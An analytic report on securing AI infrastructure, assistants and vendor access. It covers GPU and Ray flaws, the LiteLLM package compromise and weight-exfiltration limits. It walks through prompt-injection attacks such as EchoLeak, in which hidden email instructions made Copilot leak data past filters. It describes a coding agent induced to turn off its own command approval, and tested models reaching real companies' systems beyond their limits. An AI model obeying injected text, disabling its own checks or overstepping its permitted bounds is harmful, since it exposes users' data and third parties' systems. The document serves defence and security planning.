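Containers make it easy to run many people's programs on one machine, but the containers all share that machine's operating system. In May 2025, researchers at Wiz reported a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. To prepare a new container, the toolkit ran a helper program with full control of the host machine, and the helper accepted some of its settings from the container. A malicious container could therefore take over the host. If a cloud provider rented that machine to several customers, the container could then read the other customers' data and models.

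Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 and treats internet exposure as irrelevant to patching order, because the attack arrives inside the container. Many companies patch internet-facing machines first and would have left this flaw until last. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines, which give each customer a separate operating system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation when it assessed the flaw that July, according to the CVE Program.

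Wiz also found that an attacker with no account could combine three smaller faults in Triton to take over the server. Triton divides its work between processes that share a private area of memory, and an error message revealed that area's name. A feature meant to speed up large requests let users name a memory area for Triton to use, and Triton didn't check that the area belonged to the user. Together, these faults let an attacker read and change Triton's private memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* warns that the attacker could then steal models or alter their answers.

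NVIDIA took 59 days from Wiz's report to publish a fix for the toolkit and 81 days for Triton. Both are within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow, and two cases that Wiz chose to publicise aren't enough to establish what is typical. But the 90-day allowance is based on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw before it is fixed, which is less likely now that attackers can search with AI. Meanwhile, a developer's engineers can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of, so they depend on segmentation and the stronger barrier Wiz recommends.

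### Should Ray have required a password?

Ray is a popular framework for spreading Python programs across many machines. It is designed to run whatever code its users send, and for years it did so without authenticating them by default. Researchers registered this as a vulnerability in 2023, but the developers disputed it. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), still labels the vulnerability "Disputed" and records the developers' position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. In November 2025 a security company registered Ray's lack of default authentication as a new vulnerability. The entry was void within a week because, according to NVD, the vendor's own security model did not treat the behaviour as a valid vulnerability and an earlier entry already covered it.

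Ray's developers have a reasonable case that protection has to come from outside the cluster. Ray's security guide says that Ray can't distinguish a tuning experiment from an attempt to take over the machine. Ray also doesn't separate jobs within a cluster, so even with a login page, groups that shouldn't trust each other would need separate clusters.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand at the time of Oligo's first report in March 2024. Some were decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. Even so, criminals were using Ray's ordinary feature for running jobs to mine cryptocurrency on other people's GPUs and look for cloud credentials. They used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners wouldn't notice.

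A controlled network can also fail to keep attackers out. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious web page send commands to a copy of Ray on a developer's laptop. The attack could work even on a well-guarded office network because it came through the developer's own browser. Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 in November 2025. Nearly nine months later, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are using and gave federal agencies three days to patch. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, the company behind Ray, advises teams to check old container images, notebooks and lists of pinned software versions, where an outdated copy can survive an upgrade.

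Ray's developers have since largely conceded the practical point. Version 2.52.0 added an optional token, a secret that every machine and user of a cluster must present. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. I think they should have turned it on by default in 2023, because a beginner may not know that authentication is missing, and an expert who wants an open cluster can turn it off. But the token offers only modest protection, because everyone on a cluster shares it, it never expires, and Ray stores it unencrypted. A departing employee who copied it can still use it until someone restarts the cluster with a new one.

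### A poisoned package from a genuine source

Engineers can configure every server correctly and still install an attacker's code with a software package. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, so the machines that run it tend to hold keys to several paid services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware ran on installation and sent credentials and files to the attackers.

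The compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that they were downloaded more than 40,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 3 million downloads a day, or some 83,000 in 40 minutes, so many of the downloads in that period were presumably of older versions. Trend Micro explains that the attack was discovered quickly because the attackers had made a mistake that caused the malware to keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

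In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that their build system ran automatically. The system always downloaded the latest version of Trivy, which attackers had compromised. Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived credentials used to publish new versions of LiteLLM. The attack would probably have failed if LiteLLM had kept the scanner at a fixed version, run it in a separate environment or used credentials that expired within minutes.

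The founders began making all three changes. They also started signing releases, so that users can detect a package published with a stolen password, and advertised for a security engineer. LiteLLM's container image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

An AI developer can protect itself by having its package mirror wait seven days before accepting a new release, which would have kept out these malicious versions. The same rule delays security fixes by a week, when attackers may need only hours to exploit the flaws that the fixes reveal. Someone therefore has to be able to approve an urgent fix the same day, after checking that it came from the project's real build system. If a malicious package does get in, removing it isn't enough. Datadog Security Labs advises treating every credential on the machine as stolen,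 which on a research cluster could mean replacing hundreds of keys.

### How long a terabyte takes to steal

Any of these flaws could give an intruder access to the weights, but the intruder would still have to copy them out. RAND notes that a frontier model can take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent.

If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the network lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the zone where they are stored, a thief who uses the whole allowance needs 100 days to copy them out. The limit helps only if someone notices the theft before then, and several things can shorten that time.

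The thief can shrink the file by rounding each weight from the usual 16 bits to 4, which makes the model only slightly worse. This cuts the terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which would take 25 days to send out. If the zone also has four exits with separate daily limits of 10 gigabytes, such as the main connection, a backup service, a logging service and the answers to customers, the thief needs about six days. A smaller model of 30 gigabytes takes three days through a single exit. If the developer built its model on a public one, the thief can download that and steal only the differences, which may be much smaller.

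The most serious weakness is the developer's own transfers. Every time it opens a data centre, it has to send the full terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The limit needs an exception for these transfers, so anyone who can approve a destination can bypass the limit. Besides requiring the usual two approvals, these transfers should go only to a short list of addresses that neither approver can edit.

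It is better to set the limit on outgoing data by working backwards from detection time. If the security team is confident of noticing an intruder within 30 days, and the smallest version of the model worth stealing is 250 gigabytes, all exits together should allow no more than about 8 gigabytes a day (250 divided by 30). Protecting the 30-gigabyte model as well would require a limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

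Such a limit quickly restricts researchers' work, though it barely affects downloads. If 150 researchers share 10 gigabytes a day, each gets about 67 megabytes, and sending 400 gigabytes of experimental results to a university would use up everyone's allowance for 40 days. The company can avoid most of this disruption by applying the limit only to the zone with the weights and letting people do other work elsewhere. Most work with the weights can go through an interface that makes copying difficult, as at SL3. The main exception is research on the weights themselves, where people would have to run their analysis inside the zone and take out only the charts.

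### What isolation costs in research speed

Practitioners have often chosen speed over security. vLLM's maintainers left a known flaw in an old engine because fixing it required too much rewriting, and the Triton feature that attackers could misuse was there to make large requests faster. Ray's slow move to authentication tokens shows why security is hard to add later. Every machine and user needs the same token before an upgrade, and anyone without it loses access to the cluster.

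Isolation takes much less work when the platform provides it. Anyscale has announced network rules and automatic machine certificates for Ray on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers. Red Hat applies similar controls to every Ray cluster on its own AI platform and reports that building them in made the design simpler. Red Hat sells that platform and doesn't report whether researchers worked faster or slower. But the reasoning is sound, because a researcher who starts a cluster with one command doesn't mind if the command also sets up certificates. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also aims for data centres that are both secure and productive.

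Better engineering can't remove all of the cost, because separate clusters leave some GPUs idle. Suppose two groups share 1,000 GPUs, and one day the first needs 600 and the second needs 300. A shared cluster can run all of this work. If each group has its own 500 GPUs, the first is 100 short while the second has 200 idle. At $3 an hour for each GPU, those 200 cost $14,400 a day.

A strict boundary is worth the burden when it separates a research group from the model servers, or from a cluster where outside collaborators run their own programs, but not when it separates two research groups that already share code and talk informally. A developer that can maintain only one strict boundary should put it around the most valuable weights and leave the experiments outside it fairly unrestricted.

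## Securing assistants and agents that customers use

Strict access limits work for a weight file because few people and programs need to read it, but an assistant has to read both strangers' emails and the customer's own files, often to answer a single question. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mail, chats and documents before it replies. Agents can also edit code, fill in forms or send messages. Anyone who can email an employee can therefore send text to a program that has the employee's access.

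### Why a model may obey a document

Before a model answers, the software around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and any documents a search has found into one sequence of text. The model bases its answer on the whole sequence. Markers show where each piece came from, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over a document's. But training only makes a model likely to do this, so a sentence in a document can still affect the answer as an instruction would.

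In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model will follow them. Suppose a purchasing manager asks for a summary of the week's supplier emails, and one of them contains an instruction to include the company's lowest acceptable price in any reply. A human assistant would know that a supplier shouldn't be asking for that. A model will usually ignore the request too, but not every time.

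Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, and programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that this doesn't work for language models because software can check a date or an invoice number against a fixed format, but ordinary language has none. The programmer Simon Willison makes the same comparison in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), a post about the flaw described below, and says that models can't take the source of a text into account at all. That is slightly too strong, since training helps models tell sources apart, but nobody has made them do it reliably. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to the website HackingPassion.

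An injected instruction can steal data only if the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that summarises public web pages has no private data to steal. One that reads only documents written by the company's own staff is rarely exposed to an outsider's instructions, and one that can't send data out may give a strange answer but leaks nothing. Removing any one condition is enough, so a security team can remove the one its customers will miss least.

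These conditions cover data theft but not every harm. An agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do damage without sending any data out, so those powers need separate limits.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, showed Microsoft how one email could make Copilot leak a company's data. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by then. The attacker didn't need an account at the target company, and the recipient didn't have to open the email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

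The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. If the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it along with internal documents and put everything into the same sequence. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics, such as leave and onboarding new staff. They hid instructions among these sections telling Copilot to find the most sensitive item available and add it to the web address of an image. When Copilot's answer appeared, the employee's browser tried to load the image, and that request sent the item to the attacker.

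The attacker could get anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far and any files or messages it had retrieved. That is less than the whole mailbox, but the attacker instructed Copilot to provide the most valuable part.

The researchers got past four protections that Microsoft had put in place for Copilot. Ravia (2025) lists them in the original disclosure, which has the same title as Willison's post.

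| Protection | Why it was insufficient |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Removal of outside links and images from answers | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one |
| A content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load images from | The policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it |
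| References to the documents behind an answer | The email asked its recipient not to mention it, and Copilot left it out |

The first and last rows are about how a model reads text, while the middle two are ordinary web security problems. Programmers have known for decades that a filter has to handle every way of writing the same thing, and that a trusted server which fetches addresses for strangers can carry data past a barrier. The second problem is called server-side request forgery, and OWASP included it in its 2021 list of the ten main risks to web applications. If Microsoft had closed the Teams route, the browser would have blocked the image even after the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

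Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began repairs in the spring and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the report. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and the researchers published on 11 June. Microsoft says no customers were affected, and its claim is somewhat credible because both the emails and the Teams requests passed through its own systems, where it could look for them. Nobody has reported a victim, but a victim would have had little chance of noticing, since the only visible sign might have been a broken image.

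Ravia argues that the flaw deserves a new name, "LLM scope violation", for cases where text from outside a company makes a model use the company's internal data. He points out that programmers built a specific defence against one kind of memory error once they had a specific term for it. Willison replies that this is the same prompt injection he had already seen in a dozen products. He is right about the earlier cases, which also undercut Ravia's description of EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. But Ravia's term does suggest that defenders can build a check on whether outside material has influenced an answer that contains internal data. Aim sold such a product, so it also had a commercial interest in the term.

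### The same product a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published another attack on Copilot, CVE-2026-42824, which needed a single click. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that opened Copilot's company search with the attacker's words already filled in. Copilot treated the words as instructions, searched the employee's mail and put the title of an email, where login codes often appear, into an image address.

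Two web flaws let the stolen title reach the attacker. Microsoft's software turned images in an answer into harmless text only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. The content security policy should have blocked that request, but it allowed requests to Bing, which has a feature that fetches any picture a user points to. By fetching the image, Bing passed the stolen title to the attacker's server.

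Both halves of this chain had appeared before. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported in January that Varonis had used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack that continued after the user closed the chat. The researchers were surprised that the link still worked on the business version. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier. That list has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which cover every address under a domain. After EchoLeak, someone could have checked which of those services would fetch an address supplied by a stranger. A web specialist might have needed a few weeks to do this, given how many services Microsoft runs, but it would have been a good use of their time.

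On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak researchers, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks that needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all three began with an email but got the data out in different ways. One again used an image and Bing. Another had Copilot save a document containing a link, which Microsoft's own background processing later opened. The third bypassed the network restrictions on the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw within 50 days of the first report and the other two within 110, and Cato knows of no customers affected.

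Microsoft fixed all of these flaws before publication, and a fix on its own servers protects every customer at once. But the researchers' complaint that "too little progress has been made" is fair. Microsoft had closed particular attack routes while the model could still treat an email as an instruction, and each new feature, such as saving files or running code, added a route that somebody had to find and close.

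### Coding agents and AI browsers

A coding agent reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code, and it runs commands on a machine that often holds secret keys. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot that the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported. Text planted by an attacker in material the agent read could make it edit the settings file that determined whether it asked the user before running a command. With that setting off, the attacker could make the agent run commands without the user's approval. The fix follows an old rule that a program shouldn't be able to change its own permissions.

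The flaw in Codex that exposed GitHub tokens also started with text in a code repository. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports a single weakness in four competing companies' agents, which suggests a common design choice more than one team's carelessness. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that one phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents inside a company's ChatGPT workspace.

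Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what another shows the user. An AI browser can undo this protection, because the agent is signed in wherever the user is and can carry information between sites. In August 2025 the browser company Brave showed this with Comet, a browser made by Perplexity. When the user asked Comet's assistant to summarize a Reddit page, hidden text in a comment made the assistant look up the user's email address and a one-time login code, then post both in a reply.

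Attackers can exploit some flaws in these products without writing deceptive prompts. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the extension didn't check whether the click was real, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

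OWASP maintains lists that help a team check a design against known problems like these. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with goal hijacking (making an agent pursue the attacker's aim) and also includes misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory and unexpected code execution. The order reflects experts' judgement rather than incident counts, so it is a poor guide to where to spend money. One list is also not enough. Reddy and Gujral needed both OWASP's language-model list and its web list to categorise the steps of EchoLeak.

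### The defences and what they cost

Input filters are the easiest defence to add, since they leave the rest of the product unchanged. They also miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. If a company receives 50,000 emails a day and its filter wrongly flags one in 200, the filter hides 250 legitimate emails from the assistant each day, and an employee who asks about one of them gets an incomplete answer. Ravia explains that good training data is scarce because injected text can take almost any form or tone. Most published filters have failed adaptive testing, in which testers design their attacks around the particular defence. A filter is still worth having, because it stops low-effort attacks and raises an alert that someone can investigate.

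Developers can also label outside text and train the model to treat it only as information. This takes few resources, but it relies on the same learned tendency that attackers exploit.

A firmer approach is to reduce what the assistant can read. Reddy and Gujral suggest that it answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the user asks for it. EchoLeak would then have failed in most conversations. This default is a drawback for anyone whose work involves outsiders. A salesperson who asks "what have we agreed with Novak?" wants an answer that draws on both the customer's emails and the internal price list. The company could let her combine them but turn off outside links and images for that conversation, so that only two of the three conditions hold.

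Asking the user to confirm an action works well when the question is rare and specific, such as "Send the file prices.xlsx to this new address?" It works badly as a general safeguard because answering 60 questions a day at 15 seconds each takes 15 minutes, and most users will soon start clicking yes without reading or look for a setting like "Act without asking". Confirmation should therefore be compulsory for actions that send data somewhere new or can't be undone, and the agent should be unable to turn it off.

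Blocking the routes by which data can leave protects against theft even when the model has already followed the attacker's instructions. Reddy and Gujral rated eight defences against EchoLeak's steps, and three of the four that they expected to stop the final leak restrict where links and images can point. Their ratings are based on reasoning, because they ran no experiments, although a note on the ratings refers to "our tests". The Copilot disclosures support that reasoning, because every one of those attacks depended on a route out that Microsoft had overlooked.

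The block has to cover everything that can make a request, including images, saved files and the code sandbox, and it must apply while an answer is still arriving. Customers lose pictures from other websites and clickable links to outside sources. Most office workers could accept this in a mail assistant, but it's much harder to accept in an AI browser, whose purpose is to visit outside sites.

#### Keeping outside text away from decisions

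CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to limit the harm when a model is fooled, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen. Suppose a user says, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting." One model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. A second model reads the notes and extracts the name and address, but it has no tools and can't change the program. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

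If an attacker has edited the notes to give a false address for Bob, the second model may well extract it. But the software records that the address came from a document that outsiders can edit, and it checks a written rule before sending anything. Nothing written in the notes can change that rule, which might allow confidential documents to go only to addresses in the company directory. The software would then block the email or prompt the user.

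On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a similar agent without them. A company might accept the lower completion rate for payments but not for drafting routine replies.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write and maintain for every tool. It also doesn't cover text that misleads the user directly. If an email falsely says that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the assistant's summary may repeat it. The design also fits some tasks poorly. When a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a colleague's email, the agent's actions are supposed to depend on that outside text, so the first model can't plan them in advance.

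The best choice among these defences depends on the product. For a mail assistant, blocking the routes by which data can leave protects a lot and inconveniences customers fairly little. A coding agent can work in a sandbox that reaches only the company's package mirror and contains only the keys the task needs. An AI browser meets all three conditions by design, so the best available measure may be a separate profile signed in only to the sites a task requires. Payments and other high-stakes actions justify a design like CaMeL.

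### How low does the success rate have to be?

As with other filters, even a low success rate matters when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 attempts give a 99.996% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is still 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 100,000.

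Developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In November 2025 Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave results from a prompt injection benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. That model has several successors, and rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable, but these figures are useful because they include repeated attempts.

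If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7% rate would have given 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder than others, and a hundred attempts at a hard one may all fail. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger when attempts resemble each other, but understates it when attackers learn from their failures. They can often do this cheaply by buying a subscription to the same product and practising on their own mailbox until something works. The victim's logs will show only the final attempt.

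Some attacks let the attacker adapt during the theft. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that gave an attacker a live channel into an employee's Copilot session. The attacker could send a prompt, read the reply and then choose the next prompt.

A customer who reads a system card should look for the attack success rate after many attempts, and check whether the attackers could adapt and whether the test covered the whole product or only the model. A 5% rate may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a badly written summary, but even 0.1% is too high if a single success exposes every file an employee can open.

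### The skills this work needs

A web specialist would probably have questioned the Teams and Bing entries in Microsoft's policy, and would know to clean an answer before the browser displays it. But web training encourages the belief that hostile input has a recognisable form and that the right filter solves the problem. Someone who believes this may block only the email described in a bug report, and be surprised when a more politely worded version works a week later.

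A model researcher would expect the politer version of the attack and would know how to measure success against attackers who adapt, but may never have read a content security policy. They might spend three months lowering the rate of successful injections from 2% to 0.5% when a colleague could have blocked the route by which data leaves in an afternoon.

The work also takes someone who can design permissions and someone who can trace data through search, model, browser and background services, across different teams' code. Few people can do all of this, so a developer will usually need to put a web specialist and a model researcher on the same review. Suppose they are reviewing an assistant that schedules meetings. The researcher tests whether an email can make it add a confidential note to an invitation. The web specialist checks the invitation page for outside links and finds none. They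 have to compare findings to see that the calendar service emails every invitation to all the guests, including the person who sent the original email.

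## Controlling access by vendors, contractors and staff

Comparing findings is harder when the people involved work for different companies, and an AI developer gives many outside companies access to its systems. Suppliers measure traffic on its website, contractors grade its models' answers, and testing firms receive new models before customers do. The developer has to decide what each outsider and employee can access and for how long, check how they use that access, and make sure it ends. Removing access is the easiest step to forget because people don't complain when their logins keep working.

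### What an analytics supplier held

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel's systems and copied some of this data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers among the affected data, but no chats, passwords, keys or payment details.

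Mixpanel discovered the intrusion itself, on 9 November according to OpenAI and 8 November according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), which says it began with a phishing text message. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until 25 November. For more than two weeks, OpenAI lacked the file that showed which customers to warn about convincing fake emails. OpenAI announced the breach on 26 November, stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers. In December it corrected the announcement because the data also covered some ChatGPT users, such as people who had written to the help centre. OpenAI says it had already notified these users with everyone else.

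OpenAI could have limited the damage by sending the analytics service random numbers instead of names and addresses. The service has to tell visitors apart, and a random number does that as well as a name. If OpenAI had kept the list matching numbers to names on its own servers, the thief would have had no addresses to write to. The drawback is that an employee who wants to contact a customer with a problem has to look up the name in a second system.

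### A contractor's login and an unreleased model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to about 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to the model the day it was announced. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the group used that person's credentials.

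*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which they knew about from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, from Tom's Hardware, traces that breach to the compromise of LiteLLM. The compromised package was online for about 40 minutes in March and seems to have helped the group find Anthropic's unreleased model a few weeks later.

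The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests it learned of the problem from outside. The company saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

A guessed address should have produced only an error message. Anthropic could have ensured this by limiting each contractor's login to the models in that person's current assignment. The Decoder adds that, according to Bloomberg's source, the group could also use other unreleased models. If so, the login gave access to far more models than it should have.

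David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. But this leak came through an evaluation contractor, so a shorter customer list might not have prevented it. Accepting logins only from registered laptops would have made a shared password much less useful. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was still developing security practices at the end of August for partners who use the successor model, Mythos 5.

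### Tests that reached real companies

Developers also hire specialists to measure how well a new model can hack. The testers run it with some safeguards off to see its full ability, so safety depends heavily on the test environment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models being tested had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems.

The same vendor, Irregular, ran the tests behind all three disclosures, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Two other incidents from that summer are easy to confuse with these but involved different testers. One arose in AISI's own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The other, an intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's internal tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

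| Tester and models | Internet access | Who noticed | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Anthropic's models | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the affected companies on 27 July |
| Irregular, OpenAI's models | Open by mistake | Irregular, after Anthropic had alerted it | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Irregular, Meta's model | Open by mistake | Unclear | Meta told the public on 5 August |
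| AISI, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Open on purpose | AISI's security monitoring, on 28 July | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August |

#### The check that neither side made

Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Neither company knew the models had access until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months.

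An engineer could have found the internet connection in minutes by trying to open an outside website from each machine in the test environment. Irregular ran the environment and Anthropic wrote the instructions, so either could have checked, but each apparently relied on the other. The contract should name one company to check the connection before every test and require the other to see the result.

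#### A name that belonged to someone else

Irregular had also given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Meta told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was how its model broke into a real company. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it normally checks such names but missed this little-known site. It now proposes to repeat the check before each run, since people register new sites all the time. Registering the fictional name would be simpler and costs a few dollars a year. Irregular could also use an ending such as ".test", which nobody can register, though a model might realise that the target is fake.

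The limits of the exercise were also unclear. According to Anthropic's later assessment, none of the instructions in its four incidents stated which systems were in bounds. AISI listed the permitted networks and several forbidden systems. But it had switched on internet access so that the models could download tools, and OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI never told them what else they could or could not do online. AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

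#### Irregular's defence

Irregular says these incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour raises alarms constantly. This makes monitoring hard, but it doesn't excuse the open connection, because any traffic to an outside address from an environment that is supposed to be closed is a fault, whatever the model is doing.

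Irregular's report is weaker on the scale of the issue. It attributes the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, complains that the report lacks dates, named owners for the fixes and any criteria for checking them. A client is more likely to get all three if the contract requires them.

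#### New terms for testers

Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with reduced safeguards to block the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. They must also put the limits into the model's instructions, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor each run live so they can stop it if the model exceeds those limits. Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for now, according to Semafor. Irregular still argues that some tests need a connection because real attackers have one. For those tests, a short list of permitted sites would keep much of the realism with far less risk.

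Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. It concedes that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A project to secure the company's own systems can easily leave out a vendor's, even when the vendor is running the company's most capable model. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter asking who at the company may approve a test with reduced safeguards, whether staff watched these tests live, and how the company notifies outsiders whose systems a model has entered. Any developer should be able to answer these questions before it sends a model to a tester.

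### Staff who take secrets

Employees don't need to steal a login because they already have one, and RAND puts even a single insider in the same class of threat as a crime syndicate. The clearest court case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US indictment, he began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centre software in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

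Google did not question Ding about his uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after the first one. Google has one of the most experienced security departments in the industry, so a younger AI company should not assume that it would do better. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding, because he took documents, which are too small to exceed it.

Disputes between developers are harder to interpret. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential material before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. The judge found that xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, and did not decide whether any employee had taken confidential material.

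California, where most of these companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. A company there can't prevent a researcher from leaving with what she remembers, so it has to focus on files and logins. It can close her accounts within the hour, collect her devices and review what she downloaded in her last two months. A new employer should ask her in writing to bring nothing with her, which protects both of them if her former employer sues.

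### How closely to watch researchers

Monitoring might have caught Ding sooner, but most of its alerts are likely to be false because theft is rare. Suppose a company has 400 researchers and its monitoring wrongly flags 1% of them each month. If it also catches one thief over two years, 96 of its 97 alerts will have been false. Someone should therefore examine the logs quietly before questioning anyone, and an alert alone should never count against an employee.

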